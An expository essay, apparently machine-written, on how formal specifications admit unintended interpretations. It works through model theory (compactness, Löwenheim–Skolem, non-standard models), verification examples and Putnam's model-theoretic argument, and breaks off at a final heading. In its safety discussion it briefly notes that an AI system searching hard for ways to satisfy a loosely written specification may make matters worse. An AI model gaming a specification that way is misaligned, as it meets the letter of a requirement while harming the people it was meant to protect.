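# Unintended interpretations of formal specifications and Putnam's model-theoretic argument

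## What is an interpretation of a formal specification?

A formal specification is a statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. Engineers write specifications for aircraft controllers, compilers and medical devices because a program called a verifier can prove that software meets its specification on every possible input, whereas testing covers only some inputs. But a formal language consists of symbols and rules for combining them, and the symbols have no meaning until somebody assigns one. Results in mathematical logic show that the same sentences can be true under interpretations their authors did not intend. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam drew on these results to argue for the much broader conclusion that nothing we say can fix what our words refer to. If he was right, nothing we say can fix what the symbols in a specification refer to either.

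### Symbols, structures and truth

The *signature* of a formal language is its set of non-logical symbols. These include names for single objects, predicates for properties and relations, and sometimes symbols for functions. Logical words such as "not", "if … then" and "for all" are not part of the signature. In *first-order logic*, the standard system, "for all" and "there is" range only over objects, not over sets of objects or relations between them.

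The Open Logic Project's *Semantics of First-Order Logic* defines a *structure* for a signature as a *domain*, which can be any non-empty set of objects, together with an assignment. The assignment, called the *interpretation*, gives each name an object from the domain, each one-place predicate a set of such objects, and each two-place predicate a set of ordered pairs of them. The set assigned to a predicate is its *extension*, which contains the things the predicate is true of. Many logicians use "structure", "interpretation" and "model" for the same thing, but the dispute over unintended readings is much easier to follow if one keeps them apart.

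Almost anything can serve as a structure under this definition. The language of set theory has a single two-place symbol, which its users read as "is a member of". The Open Logic Project points out that a set of people, with the symbol standing for "is older than", is technically also a structure for that language. Some axioms of set theory are false in this structure, but every axiom has a truth value in it.

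In 1933 the Polish logician Alfred Tarski published an account of how a sentence gets its truth value, and in 1956 he and Robert Vaught adapted it to structures, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* recounts. The rule depends on the form of the sentence. An atomic sentence applies a predicate to names. For example, Hit(a) is true in a structure if and only if the object that the name a stands for belongs to the extension of Hit.

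Tarski defined truth for quantified sentences by letting variables stand for objects temporarily. "For all x, G(x)" is true in a structure if and only if G(x) holds whichever object of the domain x stands for. The variable has to stand for something because G(x) is otherwise neither true nor false. The definition works even if some objects have no names. The example below needs only two other clauses. "Not F" holds exactly when F does not, and "if F then G" fails only when F holds and G does not.

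### The hospital robot

Take a delivery robot in a small hospital ward. The domain has four objects: two patients, Ana and Ben, and two carts, c1 and c2. The signature has two one-place predicates, Patient and Hit. On the intended interpretation, Patient stands for the set {Ana, Ben} and Hit stands for the set of things the robot has hit. The specification is a single sentence:

*for all x, if Patient(x) then not Hit(x)*

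or, in symbols, ∀x (Patient(x) → ¬Hit(x)).

Suppose the robot hits cart c1 and nothing else, so the extension of Hit is {c1}. To find the truth value of the specification, we let x stand for each object in turn. Ana and Ben are patients, and neither is in the extension of Hit, so the conditional holds for both. The carts are not patients, so it holds for them whether or not the robot hits them. The specification is therefore true. If the robot hits Ana instead, the extension of Hit is {Ana}, and the conditional fails when x stands for Ana. The specification is then false, because the conditional must hold for every object.

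| x stands for | Conditional when the robot hits c1 | Conditional when the robot hits Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | holds | fails |
| Ben | holds | holds |
| c1 | holds | holds |
| c2 | holds | holds |
| **Specification** | **true** | **false** |

A *theory* is a set of sentences, so the specification is a theory with one sentence. A *model* of a theory is a structure in which every sentence of the theory is true. (This sense of "model" is unrelated to the trained models of machine learning.) The structure in which the robot has hit only c1 is a model of the specification, but the one in which it has hit Ana is not.

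Each predicate can have any of 16 sets as its extension, so there are 256 structures on this domain. The specification is true exactly when the two extensions have no object in common. Each object can then be in Patient, in Hit, or in neither, so 3⁴ = 81 of the 256 structures are models. In one of them, the extension of Patient is empty and the extension of Hit contains the entire ward, including Ana and Ben.

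Two structures are *isomorphic* when their objects can be paired one-to-one in a way that preserves everything in the signature. According to Chen's *Mathematical Logic (IV)*, this means that objects stand in a relation in one structure if and only if their partners stand in the corresponding relation in the other, and that names and functions match up likewise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Model Theory: Core Ideas* gives the example of a theory with three true sentences about sprinters: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not. All three sentences are still true if the domain is the numbers 3, 4 and 5, "Bolt" stands for 3, "Gatlin" for 4 and "Powell" for 5, and "is Jamaican" stands for the odd numbers. Pairing each runner with his number is an isomorphism between this structure and the intended one, and isomorphic structures agree on the truth value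 of every sentence.

The converse does not hold. The Open Logic Project's *Isomorphic Structures* notes that two structures can make exactly the same first-order sentences true and still be very different, even in the size of their domains. Showing this takes theorems rather than toy examples. The models of the robot's specification differ in a much plainer way. In one the robot has hit nothing on the ward, in another it has hit a cart, and no pairing of objects turns the first into the second.

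### What the symbols stand for and what the sentence allows

People who ask whether a specification means what they intended are usually asking both what its symbols stand for and which states of the world it allows once those symbols have their meanings. These two questions are easy to confuse, partly because we can't tell them apart by looking at a structure alone.

For example, suppose the robot hits Ana, and cart c1 is the only thing in the ward with a squeaky wheel. If we read Hit as "has a squeaky wheel", its extension is {c1} and the specification is true. This structure is identical to the one for the run in which the robot bumped a cart and harmed nobody, with the same four objects and the same two extensions. In the harmless run, Hit had the extension {c1} because the robot bumped c1, but here it does because of how we chose to read the word.

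Philosophers of logic have long argued over the same ambiguity. MacFarlane (2000), in *What is Modeled by Truth in All Models?*, observes that the truth value of "there are winged dogs" could change because the words changed meaning or because somebody genetically engineered dogs with wings. John Etchemendy, whose criticism of the standard definition of logical truth MacFarlane is answering, had considered both varying the meanings while holding the world fixed and varying the world while holding the meanings fixed. MacFarlane is interested in what makes a sentence logically true, and he argues that logicians need a further sense of "possible interpretation" that underlies both. For a specification the two kinds of variation are enough, since Putnam's argument concerns changes of meaning and a robot's behaviour is a change in the world.

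A sentence's truth can also change over time while the meanings of its words stay fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* illustrates this with the sentence "He is killing all of them", where "he" is Alfonso Arblaster and "them" are the pigeons now in his loft. If Arblaster kills the pigeons today, the sentence is true today and false tomorrow, since nobody can kill the same pigeons twice. Logicians handle such cases by adding an index, so that a sentence is true *at* a time or *at* a state of the world. The robot's specification needs something similar. The intended meaning of Hit is closer to a rule than to a set, since it gives, for each state the ward could be in, the set of things the robot has hit in that state. An *unintended interpretation* is then any other reading under which the specification is still true.

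With the intended rule in place, and Patient fixed as {Ana, Ben}, there are 16 possible extensions for Hit, and the specification allows four of them: nothing, c1, c2, or both carts. Even when Hit has its intended meaning, the things the robot itself strikes, a patient can still be hurt. If the robot shoves c1, and c1 rolls into Ana and bruises her, the sentence is true because the robot struck only the cart. Programmers know this kind of failure well. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether formal specifications match the English requests behind them, gives the example of a program that is supposed to sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, because nobody wrote down that the output must contain the same items as the input. The symbols all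 have their intended meanings here, and the repair is to add the missing condition. It is much less clear whether adding sentences can also rule out the squeaky-wheel reading, because any new symbols will need readings too.

Engineers who worry about what a symbol stands for write it down. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, recommends using a designation, which pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising the thing in the world. Mother(x, y), for instance, might be paired with "x is the genetic mother of y", since the word "mother" alone would leave it unclear whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count. Hit would need a similar rule. Jackson remarks that we may be unsure whether one car hit another in a traffic incident, but not whether somebody hit a key on a keyboard. A robot brushing against Ana's blanket is more like the case of the cars. Jackson concedes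 that the rules are never perfect and asks only that they be good enough for the world the system will operate in.

When a specification leaves the rules out, readers guess the meaning of each term from its name, and when an assertion looks false they adjust the guess instead of challenging the assertion. Jackson connects this habit to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator was responding to the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not to the valve's position. Jackson thinks an explicit designation for "valve shut" would have made that mistake harder to make, which seems right, though he counts the indicator as only one contributory cause of the accident. But a designation is itself written in English. Engineers can normally take the meaning of English for granted, and Putnam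 challenges that assumption.

### Why the question arises for safety

A proof shows that a sentence holds, but people care about the harm or honesty that the sentence is supposed to express. In first-order logic, a sentence can be proved from some assumptions exactly when it is true in every model of those assumptions, so the proof never depends on what the symbols Patient and Hit stand for. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on coding with AI agents, specifications describe what code should do, and verification checks that the code does it. The check can succeed even when the description is wrong. The part of Amster and colleagues' test set written for the verifier Dafny contains 182 deliberately mismatched pairs of request and specification, and Dafny accepts every one. This is by design, so the figure doesn't measure how often such mismatches occur in ordinary work, but it does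 show that a verifier cannot detect them. The words that matter for AI safety are also harder to define than "sorted". In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want proofs that an AI system is safe relative to a *world model* (a mathematical description of how the world responds to the system's actions), but they admit that "harm" is vague and hard to formalise, and that a ban on lying raises similar problems. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use "honest" in a technical sense, roughly calibrated and non-strategic, so an honest predictor may still be mistaken.

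Computer scientists have argued about this gap between symbols and the world for decades. In *Making Software Meaningful*, Meng, Namazov and colleagues (2026) recall that Edsger Dijkstra asserted that computers can only manipulate symbols, and that Terry Winograd replied that the computers around him were issuing payroll checks and keeping his car's brakes from locking. They write that formal methods researchers paid less attention to what software means in its area of use as code verification became more popular.

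The first questions are how much first-order axioms leave open and whether Putnam's conclusion follows from the theorems. Could Ana's causal contact with the people who name her tie the name to her? Could a stronger logic fix the interpretation, or the fact that being a patient is a more natural property than most? Even if none of these works, which of the remaining interpretations would lead a robot to act differently? And were the specifications that have gone wrong in practice interpreted strangely, or just loosely written? An AI system that searches hard for ways to satisfy a loose sentence may make matters worse. For systems that learn from data, it is also not obvious that their concepts match ours, or that anyone could find a notion of truth inside them by testing for consistency. Finally, for those who hope to prove AI systems safe relative to a world model, is indeterminate interpretation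 the main obstacle, or is it minor compared with the difficulty of writing down what they want?

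## How much do first-order axioms leave open?

The robot's specification had 81 models out of 256 structures, few enough to list by hand. But many theories are about infinitely many things, such as the whole numbers or all the lists a program might have to sort. Logicians proved between 1915 and 1936 that no set of first-order axioms for such a theory can eliminate every model that isn't isomorphic to the intended one.

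### Compactness

According to the *compactness theorem*, a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite subset of it does. The converse is obvious, since a model of the whole set is a model of each subset. The theorem is more surprising, because different finite subsets might have different models.

Eastaugh (2012) recounts that Kurt Gödel first obtained the compactness theorem in 1930 from his completeness theorem, which is that every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model. A set is consistent if no contradiction can be derived from it. So if a set T has no model, a contradiction can be derived from T. The derivation is finite, so it uses only finitely many sentences of T. Those sentences form a finite subset of T that also has no model.

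An exercise in Miller's *Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (1995) uses the same idea in a simpler logic without quantifiers. Infinitely many students each want a place in one class from their own finite list of acceptable classes, and each class has finitely many places. If the school can accommodate every finite group of students, it can accommodate all of them. This can fail if a student's list is infinite. Suppose each class has one place, student 1 will take only class 1, student 2 only class 2, and so on, while one extra student will take any class. The school can accommodate any finite group, because some class is always left for the extra student, but it can't accommodate everybody. Stating what the extra student wants would require an infinitely long sentence, "class 1 or class 2 or class 3 or …", and first-order sentences are finite.

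### The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems

A set is *countable* if we can list its members, possibly in an endless list, so that each has a definite position. The whole numbers are countable and so are the fractions, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the real numbers are not. Infinite sets therefore come in different sizes. Leopold Löwenheim proved in 1915 that a first-order sentence with a model has a countable model, and in 1922 Thoralf Skolem extended the result to countable sets of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem’s Paradox* gives two sharper versions, which apply to any language with countably many symbols:

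- **Downward.** If a structure has infinite size κ, and λ is a smaller infinite size, then the structure has a substructure of size λ in which exactly the same sentences are true.
- **Upward.** If a theory has an infinite model and A is any infinite set, then the theory has a model whose domain is the same size as A.

A substructure has a smaller domain, and each symbol stands for what it stood for before, cut down to the objects that remain.

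To prove the downward theorem for countable λ, we start with any countably infinite set of objects from the original domain. We then consider every true statement of the form "there is an x such that φ(x)", where the formula φ may mention objects already in our set. For each statement, we choose one witness, meaning an object that makes φ true, and add it to the set. The enlarged set is still countable, because there are only countably many formulas and countably many ways to fill them in with objects from the set. The new objects give rise to new existential statements, so we repeat the step infinitely many times and take the union of the resulting sets, which is also countable. The union contains a witness for every true existential statement about its own members, because each statement mentions only finitely many members, all of which were in the set by some stage, and we added a witness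 at the next stage.

We take the pool as the new domain. Atomic sentences keep their truth values, and so do sentences built from them with "not" and "if … then". A true existential sentence stays true because its witness is in the pool, and a false one stays false because removing objects cannot create a witness. This also covers "for all", which means "there is no exception", so every sentence has the same truth value as before. For a larger λ, we start with λ objects instead.

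On the real line, with "less than" as the only symbol, we can start with the whole numbers. We then have to add a number between 0 and 1, then one in each of the new gaps, and so on. With suitable choices, we end up with exactly the fractions. Every first-order sentence about the ordering of the real numbers is therefore also true of the fractions, although there are far more real numbers than fractions. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, points out that the predicates still stand for the original relations here, and only what the quantifiers range over has changed.

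The upward theorem follows from compactness. Let T be a theory with an infinite model M. For each member a of the set A, we add a new name cₐ to the language, and for each pair of different members a and b, we add the sentence cₐ ≠ c_b to T. Any finite number of these new sentences contain only finitely many new names, and M has enough objects to give each of those names a different one. So every finite subset of the expanded theory has a model, and by compactness the whole theory does too. That model has at least as many objects as A. If it has more, we can apply the downward construction, starting from the objects with new names, to get a model the size of A.

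*Structure and Categoricity* (Button and Walsh 2015) combines the two theorems: if a first-order theory is countable and at least one of its models is infinite, then it has models of all infinite sizes. A theory is *categorical* if all its models are isomorphic. Isomorphic structures have the same size, so no countable first-order theory with an infinite model is categorical. Categoricity for such a theory requires a stronger logic.

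### A number larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the rest

Ignoring uncountable structures doesn't solve the problem, because arithmetic also has countable models that nobody intended. *Peano arithmetic*, or PA, is the standard first-order theory of the whole numbers. It has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for each formula: if the formula holds of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. To rule out as many unintended models as first-order axioms can, we can start from a far stronger theory, *true arithmetic*, which is the set of all first-order sentences of arithmetic that are true of the ordinary whole numbers.

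We add a new name c to the language, together with the axioms

*c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, c > 3, …*

with one axiom for each whole number. Any finite subset of the enlarged theory contains only finitely many of these, so there is a largest number n in them. The ordinary whole numbers are a model of that subset if we let c stand for n + 1. By compactness, the entire theory has a model, and by the downward theorem it has a countable one.

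In this model c stands for something larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. Logicians call such an object a *non-standard number*, and the model must contain many others. Every ordinary number except 0 has an immediate predecessor, and the same holds in the model, so c − 1 exists. It is also larger than every ordinary number, since otherwise c would be ordinary. The sequence c, c − 1, c − 2, … therefore descends forever without reaching the ordinary numbers. Since every number is even or odd, some number d satisfies 2d = c or 2d = c − 1, and this d is infinitely far from both 0 and c.

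Induction doesn't exclude this model, because each induction axiom concerns a formula, and no formula in the language of arithmetic is true of exactly the ordinary numbers in the model. If there were such a formula, induction would prove that every number is ordinary, since 0 is ordinary and adding one to an ordinary number gives another. To exclude c we would have to write the endless sentence "every number is 0 or 1 or 2 or …", as in the example of the extra student.

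This model looks very different from the intended one, but the same sentences of arithmetic are true in both. This is because both are models of true arithmetic, which, for each arithmetic sentence, contains either that sentence or its negation.

### A search that never ends

PA is much weaker than true arithmetic, and some sentences are true in some of its models and false in others. A program can go through all derivations from the axioms of PA and halt if it finds a derivation of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the program runs forever. Gödel showed how to translate statements about derivations and programs into statements about numbers, so "PA is inconsistent" can be written as a sentence of arithmetic, which is equivalent to "this program halts".

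By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, nobody can prove its consistency from its own axioms. So we can add "PA is inconsistent" to PA as a new axiom without creating a contradiction. We can then prove in a line or two that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will halt, even though it never does.

Since this theory is consistent, it has a model. In that model, the program halts after a number of steps that can't be an ordinary number. For each ordinary n, we can prove in PA that the program has not halted after n steps, by running it for n steps and writing down what happened. The halting time is therefore larger than 0, 1, 2 and so on, as c was. Nobody could write out the "derivation" of 0 = 1 that the program finds in this model.

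An engineer who gave this theory to a verifier could get a certificate that the program terminates, and no contradiction would ever reveal the mistake. Nobody would add such an axiom by accident, but people do add convenient assumptions about their programs, and those assumptions must be true in the intended structure as well as consistent.

More axioms can settle particular disagreements. Adding "PA is consistent", for example, leaves only models in which the search goes on forever. But by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no consistent extension of PA whose axioms a computer could generate settles every sentence of arithmetic. True arithmetic settles them all, but no computer could generate it, and it still has non-standard models.

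### Skolem's paradox

Skolem drew attention to a stranger case in 1922. The standard axioms of set theory imply that uncountable sets exist. Because these axioms are first-order, they have a countable model M if they have any model. Some object m in M satisfies the formula that mathematicians read as "x is uncountable", but m has only countably many members in M, because M has only countably many objects.

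Skolem also explained why this isn't a contradiction. A set is uncountable if it is infinite and no function pairs off its members with the whole numbers. On the intended reading, "no function" covers every function there is. In M the quantifier ranges only over the objects of M, so the formula holds of m if no such function is in M. Such functions exist for m, but they all lie outside M, so "m is uncountable" is true in M even though m has only countably many members there.

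The axioms become weaker in M in the same way. On the intended reading of the power set axiom, every set has a set of all its subsets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the case where the objects in M are genuine sets and the membership symbol stands for genuine membership. The axiom then guarantees only a set of those subsets that are in M, and for an infinite set most of the subsets are missing. In other countable models the membership symbol stands for a different relation. One of these can even have the full set of real numbers as an object, because only countably many things bear the model's "membership" relation to it. So no single detailed explanation fits every countable model, but in each case the formula has a different meaning when we interpret it in the model than when we read it as mathematicians do.

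Choosing different first-order axioms for set theory would not help, since the downward theorem applies to those as well. First-order formulas can express small sizes, though. In every model of set theory, "x has seventeen members" is true of exactly the sets that have seventeen members in that model.

The axioms of set theory leave some important sentences undecided. Putnam uses this fact to answer a working mathematician who might say that having many models is harmless as long as the same sentences are true in all of them. His example is "V = L", roughly the claim that one can construct every set by a certain step-by-step procedure. Gödel showed in 1938 that it is consistent with the other axioms if they are consistent themselves, but he later came to think it false. It is true in some models of the standard axioms and false in others. Putnam's argument about language in general starts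 from this difference between models, but many set theorists share Gödel's belief that "V = L" is false, even though the axioms don't settle it.

### Verifiers and infinite structures

A similar problem arises when programmers verify systems of unlimited size, such as a protocol that should work for any number of computers. The number is always finite, but first-order logic cannot express "finite". Suppose some sentence F were true in exactly the finite structures, and we added the sentences "there are at least two things", "there are at least three things", and so on. Every finite subset of these sentences has a finite model, so by compactness the whole set has a model. That model is infinite, but F is true in it, which contradicts the assumption.

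*Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham, 2024) gives a simple example. Computers are arranged in a tree, and each may shut down only after all its immediate children have reported that they are done. The safety property is that if the root has shut down, every computer has. This can be proved for every finite tree by following the path from the root down to any computer. But the axioms also have infinite models in which the computers below the root form an endless sequence, each closer to the root than the last, with none directly beneath the root. The root then has no immediate children, so it may shut down while all the other computers are still running. This order is much like the ordinary numbers with c, c − 1, c − 2, … above them, and a verifier that works with first-order logic has to account for it.

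Elad and Shoham (2024), in *Axe ’Em*, find the same pattern in a simplified version of Paxos, a widely used protocol by which computers on a network agree on a value. Only one value is safe, and a value may be proposed in a round only if it is safe or was proposed in an earlier round. This should prevent two different values from ever being proposed, because an unsafe value would need a first round, and the rule forbids proposing it there. In the unintended model the rounds go back forever, so there can always be an earlier proposal that permits the unsafe value. No first-order theory can exclude infinite descent altogether, but two induction axioms are enough here, one for each value. They state that if the value is proposed in any round, there is an earliest round in which it is proposed. Their tool finds axioms of this kind automatically. In 20 examples from protocols and from programs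 that manipulate memory, it removed the unintended models that had blocked verification.

*Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants (2017)* describes a real verification attempt in which a property held in every finite model but failed in some infinite ones. Automatic solvers cannot find these infinite models, so engineers usually see only an "unknown" result or a timeout.

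*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Elad, Murali and Shoham, 2025) examines a common proof technique for programs with linked lists and similar data structures, in which a tool repeatedly swaps a term for its definition or the definition for the term. A linked list is a chain of memory cells, each pointing to the next. The technique can't prove, for example, that a list is still a list after we attach a new cell at its far end. In the unintended model, the chain that starts at a cell a never reaches its supposed last cell c. Every cell in the chain still counts as the start of a list ending at c, because the next cell does. The paper's test set has over 700 problems, and infinite unintended models could be found for up to 92 per cent of those that need more than this technique. Such models therefore seem to me to matter in practice, even if the test set is specialised.

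In all these cases, unintended models can stop a verifier from proving something true, but they can't make it prove something false. This is because a first-order proof covers every model of the axioms, including the intended structure if it is one of them. As Lotan and colleagues note, a safety property that holds in all structures also holds in the finite ones, but a property that holds in the finite ones may not hold in all structures. The same reasoning applies to a world model that represents positions with real numbers. By compactness, its first-order axioms also have models with distances greater than zero but smaller than all of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A proof from true axioms that the robot stays ten centimetres away from Ana still holds for ordinary distances.

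Unintended models can mislead someone who argues from the existence of a model instead of from a proof. A consistent specification has some model, but all its models may be infinite. An engineer who takes consistency as evidence that a finite system could meet the specification may be trying to build something impossible.

### Finite structures

Lotan and colleagues get around the infinite trees by showing that any violation in a tree with more than two computers would also occur in a smaller tree, so they only need to check trees with one or two computers. This works because first-order logic can express "there are at most two things", or at most k things for any particular k, even though it can't express "finite".

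In fact, if a structure is finite and its signature is finite, a single first-order sentence describes it up to isomorphism. For the ward in which the robot has bumped cart c1, the sentence is:

*There are four different things, and nothing else; the first two are patients and the other two are not; the robot has hit the third and none of the others.*

Any model of this sentence has four objects, and we can pair them with Ana, Ben, c1 and c2 so that both predicates match. We can write a sentence like this for every finite structure with a finite signature by stating how many objects there are and then describing each name, predicate and function. The sentence has no infinite models, so the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems don't apply to it, and its models can't contain anything like a non-standard number. The theorems also don't apply to specifications over a fixed, finite set of states.

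Real computers have finite memories, so in principle this covers them as well. But a gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, far too many to check one at a time. Engineers usually reason as if numbers and lists could grow without limit, and that simplification allows the infinite models. Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no program can compute the addition or the multiplication of a countable non-standard model of PA, so allowing these models doesn't mean that a computer might be calculating with non-standard numbers.

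Even the sentence about the ward doesn't determine which four things it is about. With its predicates suitably reinterpreted, it is as true of the numbers 1 to 4 as of the patients and carts, and it is also true on the squeaky-wheel reading of "hit". No further first-order sentence in the same two predicates could exclude these readings without also excluding the intended one, because isomorphic structures satisfy the same sentences.

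## What does Putnam's model-theoretic argument claim?

We can reinterpret the sentence about the ward without new objects such as numbers by keeping the patients and carts and shuffling which of them each word stands for. Putnam used this fact, along with some theorems about infinite structures, to argue against a position he called metaphysical realism. In *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*, Button pieces the position together from Putnam's writings. A metaphysical realist believes that the world consists of a fixed totality of objects that don't depend on our minds, that truth is some sort of correspondence between words and those objects, and that even the theory we would be most justified in believing might be false.

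Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, admits that he had been committed to this picture himself. In *Models and Reality* he argues against what he calls the *moderate realist*, who wants words to correspond to objects but doesn't want to credit people with a mysterious mental power of grasping those objects directly. Such a person has to explain how our ordinary use of language sets up the correspondence, and Putnam tries to show that use can't do this.

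### Swapping patients and carts

Button and Walsh call the general recipe the *push-through construction*. We take a structure and a function π that pairs its objects one-to-one with the objects of some domain, possibly the same one. We then build a new structure on that domain by three rules:

- If a name stood for a, it now stands for π(a).
- A predicate is now true of π(a₁), …, π(aₙ) exactly when it was true of a₁, …, aₙ.
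- If a function symbol stood for a function taking a to b, it now stands for one taking π(a) to π(b).

These rules make π an isomorphism, so the same sentences are true in both structures. When the two domains are the same, π is a *permutation*, which shuffles the objects.

Suppose the robot has bumped cart c1 and nothing else, and let π swap Ana with c1 and Ben with c2.

| Symbol | Intended extension | Extension after the swap |
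|---|---|---|
| Patient | {Ana, Ben} | {c1, c2} |
| Hit | {c1} | {Ana} |

"Patient" now stands for the carts, and "Hit" is true only of Ana. The specification, that no patient is hit, is still true, because neither cart is in {Ana}. If the language has a name for Ana, that name now stands for c1, and the sentence "Ana is hit" is false on both readings. If we had changed "Hit" but not the name, the sentence would have become true, which is why the argument requires adjusting every symbol at once.

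The 24 ways to shuffle four objects produce twelve different interpretations here, counting the intended one. Swapping Ana with Ben, for instance, changes neither extension. Button proves that a structure always has at least one such rival interpretation if it contains two or more objects and the language has a name, or a predicate that is true of some things and not of others. If we apply the same swap in every state the ward could be in, the specification also keeps its truth value in each one, which will matter for whether such a reading could change what a robot does.

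The permutation argument runs as follows:

1. If a word refers to one thing and not another, something about our use of language must make this so.
2. All that our use contributes is a set of sentences that an acceptable interpretation has to make true.
3. For any interpretation that makes those sentences true, some permutation gives another that makes exactly the same sentences true but assigns different things to the words.
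4. So our use of language doesn't make a word refer to one thing and not another.

Premise 3 is a theorem with a very easy proof, and it doesn't depend on the weakness of first-order logic. Sher points out in *The model-theoretic argument* that it holds in any logic with the usual kind of structures, whereas the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems apply only to some logics.

Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Button and Walsh repeat one of Putnam's examples, in which there are exactly as many cats as cherries and a permutation sends each cat to a cherry. The obvious objection is that cats, not cherries, cause us to say "cat". Putnam answered that a theory about causes is just more theory, which we can reinterpret like the rest.

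Sher objects to premise 2 for a different reason. Logicians deliberately vary the extensions of words like "cat" to find out which sentences follow from which regardless of what such words mean. She thinks it would be odd to use a tool designed to ignore the reference of these words to find out what they refer to. She also notes that some expressions, such as "is identical to" and "there are exactly two", keep their reference under every permutation. In the ward, two things are patients on either reading, even though the two readings pick out different things.

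### A theory that fits every observation

The best-known argument in *Models and Reality* concerns an ideal scientific theory, one that it would be rational to accept as more and more evidence came in. Realists think even this theory could be false. For example, if we were all brains in a vat, the theory could fit our experiences perfectly but be wrong about the world.

Putnam first defines what it means for an interpretation to fit the evidence. He calls the requirements that come from observation *operational constraints*. He builds them from an observational vocabulary, with words such as "red", "touches" and "push"; a set S of things and events that people can observe with their senses, which he wants defined broadly; and a valuation, OP, which gives the correct truth value whenever we apply an observational word to members of S. An acceptable interpretation must agree with OP. This is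 generous to the realist, because OP may contain more information than anybody could collect.

But OP covers only observed things. "Touches" also applies to pairs of molecules, and "black" to specks of dust too small to see. The operational constraints don't determine either word's extension among such unobserved things. Words like "electron" are not in the observational vocabulary, so observation constrains them only indirectly, through the sentences in which they occur.

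With this in hand, the argument is:

1. The ideal theory T is consistent, contains a name for everything in S, and implies every sentence that OP requires to be true.
2. By the completeness theorem, T has a model.
3. In that model we can replace whatever the names of observed things stand for with the observed things themselves. The observational words are then correct about everything in S.
4. The resulting interpretation satisfies every operational constraint and makes all of T true. Nothing more could be required of an intended interpretation.
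5. To be true is to be true on the intended interpretations. So T cannot be false.

Step 3 doesn't ensure that the unobserved objects in the model are parts of the world, and they might be numbers. Putnam had dealt with this problem in his 1977 paper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* sets out the same steps. If the world is infinite, and T implies that it is, then by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems T has a model of the same size as the world. We can therefore pair the objects of that model one-to-one with the parts of the world, and reinterpret T's terms so that they apply to those parts instead of the objects paired with them. T is true of the world under this interpretation.

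This argument is in one way weaker than the permutation argument. If we count Hit as an observational word and the patients and carts as observable, the operational constraints rule out the swap in the ward, because people can see that the robot bumped c1 and not Ana. Only unobserved things can then be swapped. But Putnam goes on to loosen the constraints, requiring only that the theory predict our sensations correctly. Different acceptable interpretations will then give "cat" and "dog" different extensions, just as they do "electron". How much the argument establishes therefore depends on what we count as observable, and a realist can reasonably ask why only sensations should count.

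### The V = L argument

If the axioms of set theory don't settle whether the step-by-step procedure in "V = L" yields every set, measurement might help. Button imagines tossing a perfectly random coin forever and letting s be the set of all n for which the nth toss lands heads. We have no reason to expect the procedure to yield a random set, so a realist could imagine evidence against "V = L".

Putnam grants the realist far more evidence than this. He supposes that we know the value of every measurable physical magnitude at every point of space and time with rational coordinates. That is still only a countable amount of information. If someone objects that our instruments could have stood a tiny distance away, in any of uncountably many positions, Putnam replies that we could only know such positions and results to within some rational margin, which makes the possible findings countable again.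 He then offers a theorem: for any countable set of real numbers, the standard axioms together with "V = L" have a model that contains all of them and whose whole numbers are the ordinary ones. The argument is then:

1. Only our axioms and our measurements can fix the intended interpretation of set theory.
2. Some model satisfies the axioms, agrees with every measurement and makes "V = L" true, even if the measurements reveal a set that the procedure doesn't really yield.
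3. So unless we adopt axioms that settle "V = L", it has no determinate truth value.

Putnam's model can contain such a set even though "V = L" is true in it, because its stages are not ordered as the procedure requires. The procedure's stages must be in an order with no endless descent. In the model, s does appear at some stage, but seen from outside, the stages before it descend forever, much like the non-standard numbers c, c − 1, c − 2 and so on. This descent cannot be detected from the sentences that are true in the model.

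Putnam says realists aren't entitled to respond by simply deciding to add "V ≠ L" as an axiom, since they believe that whether "V = L" is true doesn't depend on what we decide.

Bays (2001), in *On Putnam and His Models*, objects to the mathematics instead, and Button reconstructs the objection in detail. Putnam's proof applies the downward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem to L, the collection of all sets that the procedure yields. But the theorem holds only for structures whose domain is a set, and L is too large to be a set. Assuming an additional axiom about very large infinite sets repairs the proof. Some such addition seems unavoidable, because Putnam's theorem implies that the standard axioms have a model and are therefore consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove their consistency from those axioms alone.

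Bays concludes that Putnam faces a dilemma. If a realist accepts only the standard axioms, they can reject the stronger theory needed to prove that the strange model exists. If they accept the stronger theory too, they can admit that the model exists without being troubled, because it satisfies the weaker axioms but not everything they believe.

Button agrees that this damages the V = L argument as Putnam published it, though he leaves open whether somebody could find a better proof. He denies that the dilemma affects the other arguments. A realist who believes a theory T is true must also believe that T is consistent. Very weak mathematics, which nearly any realist about mathematics accepts, is enough to prove that if T is consistent, it has a countable model, so the realist must accept that T has one. Moving to the stronger theory "T, and T is consistent" doesn't help, because the same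 reasoning applies to that theory and to each further theory built this way. The permutation argument needs even less, since it starts from a model the realist already believes in, the world. Button's defence seems to me successful, but it shows only that unintended models exist. He says that a realist may still be able to explain what makes them unintended.

### How much logic the argument needs

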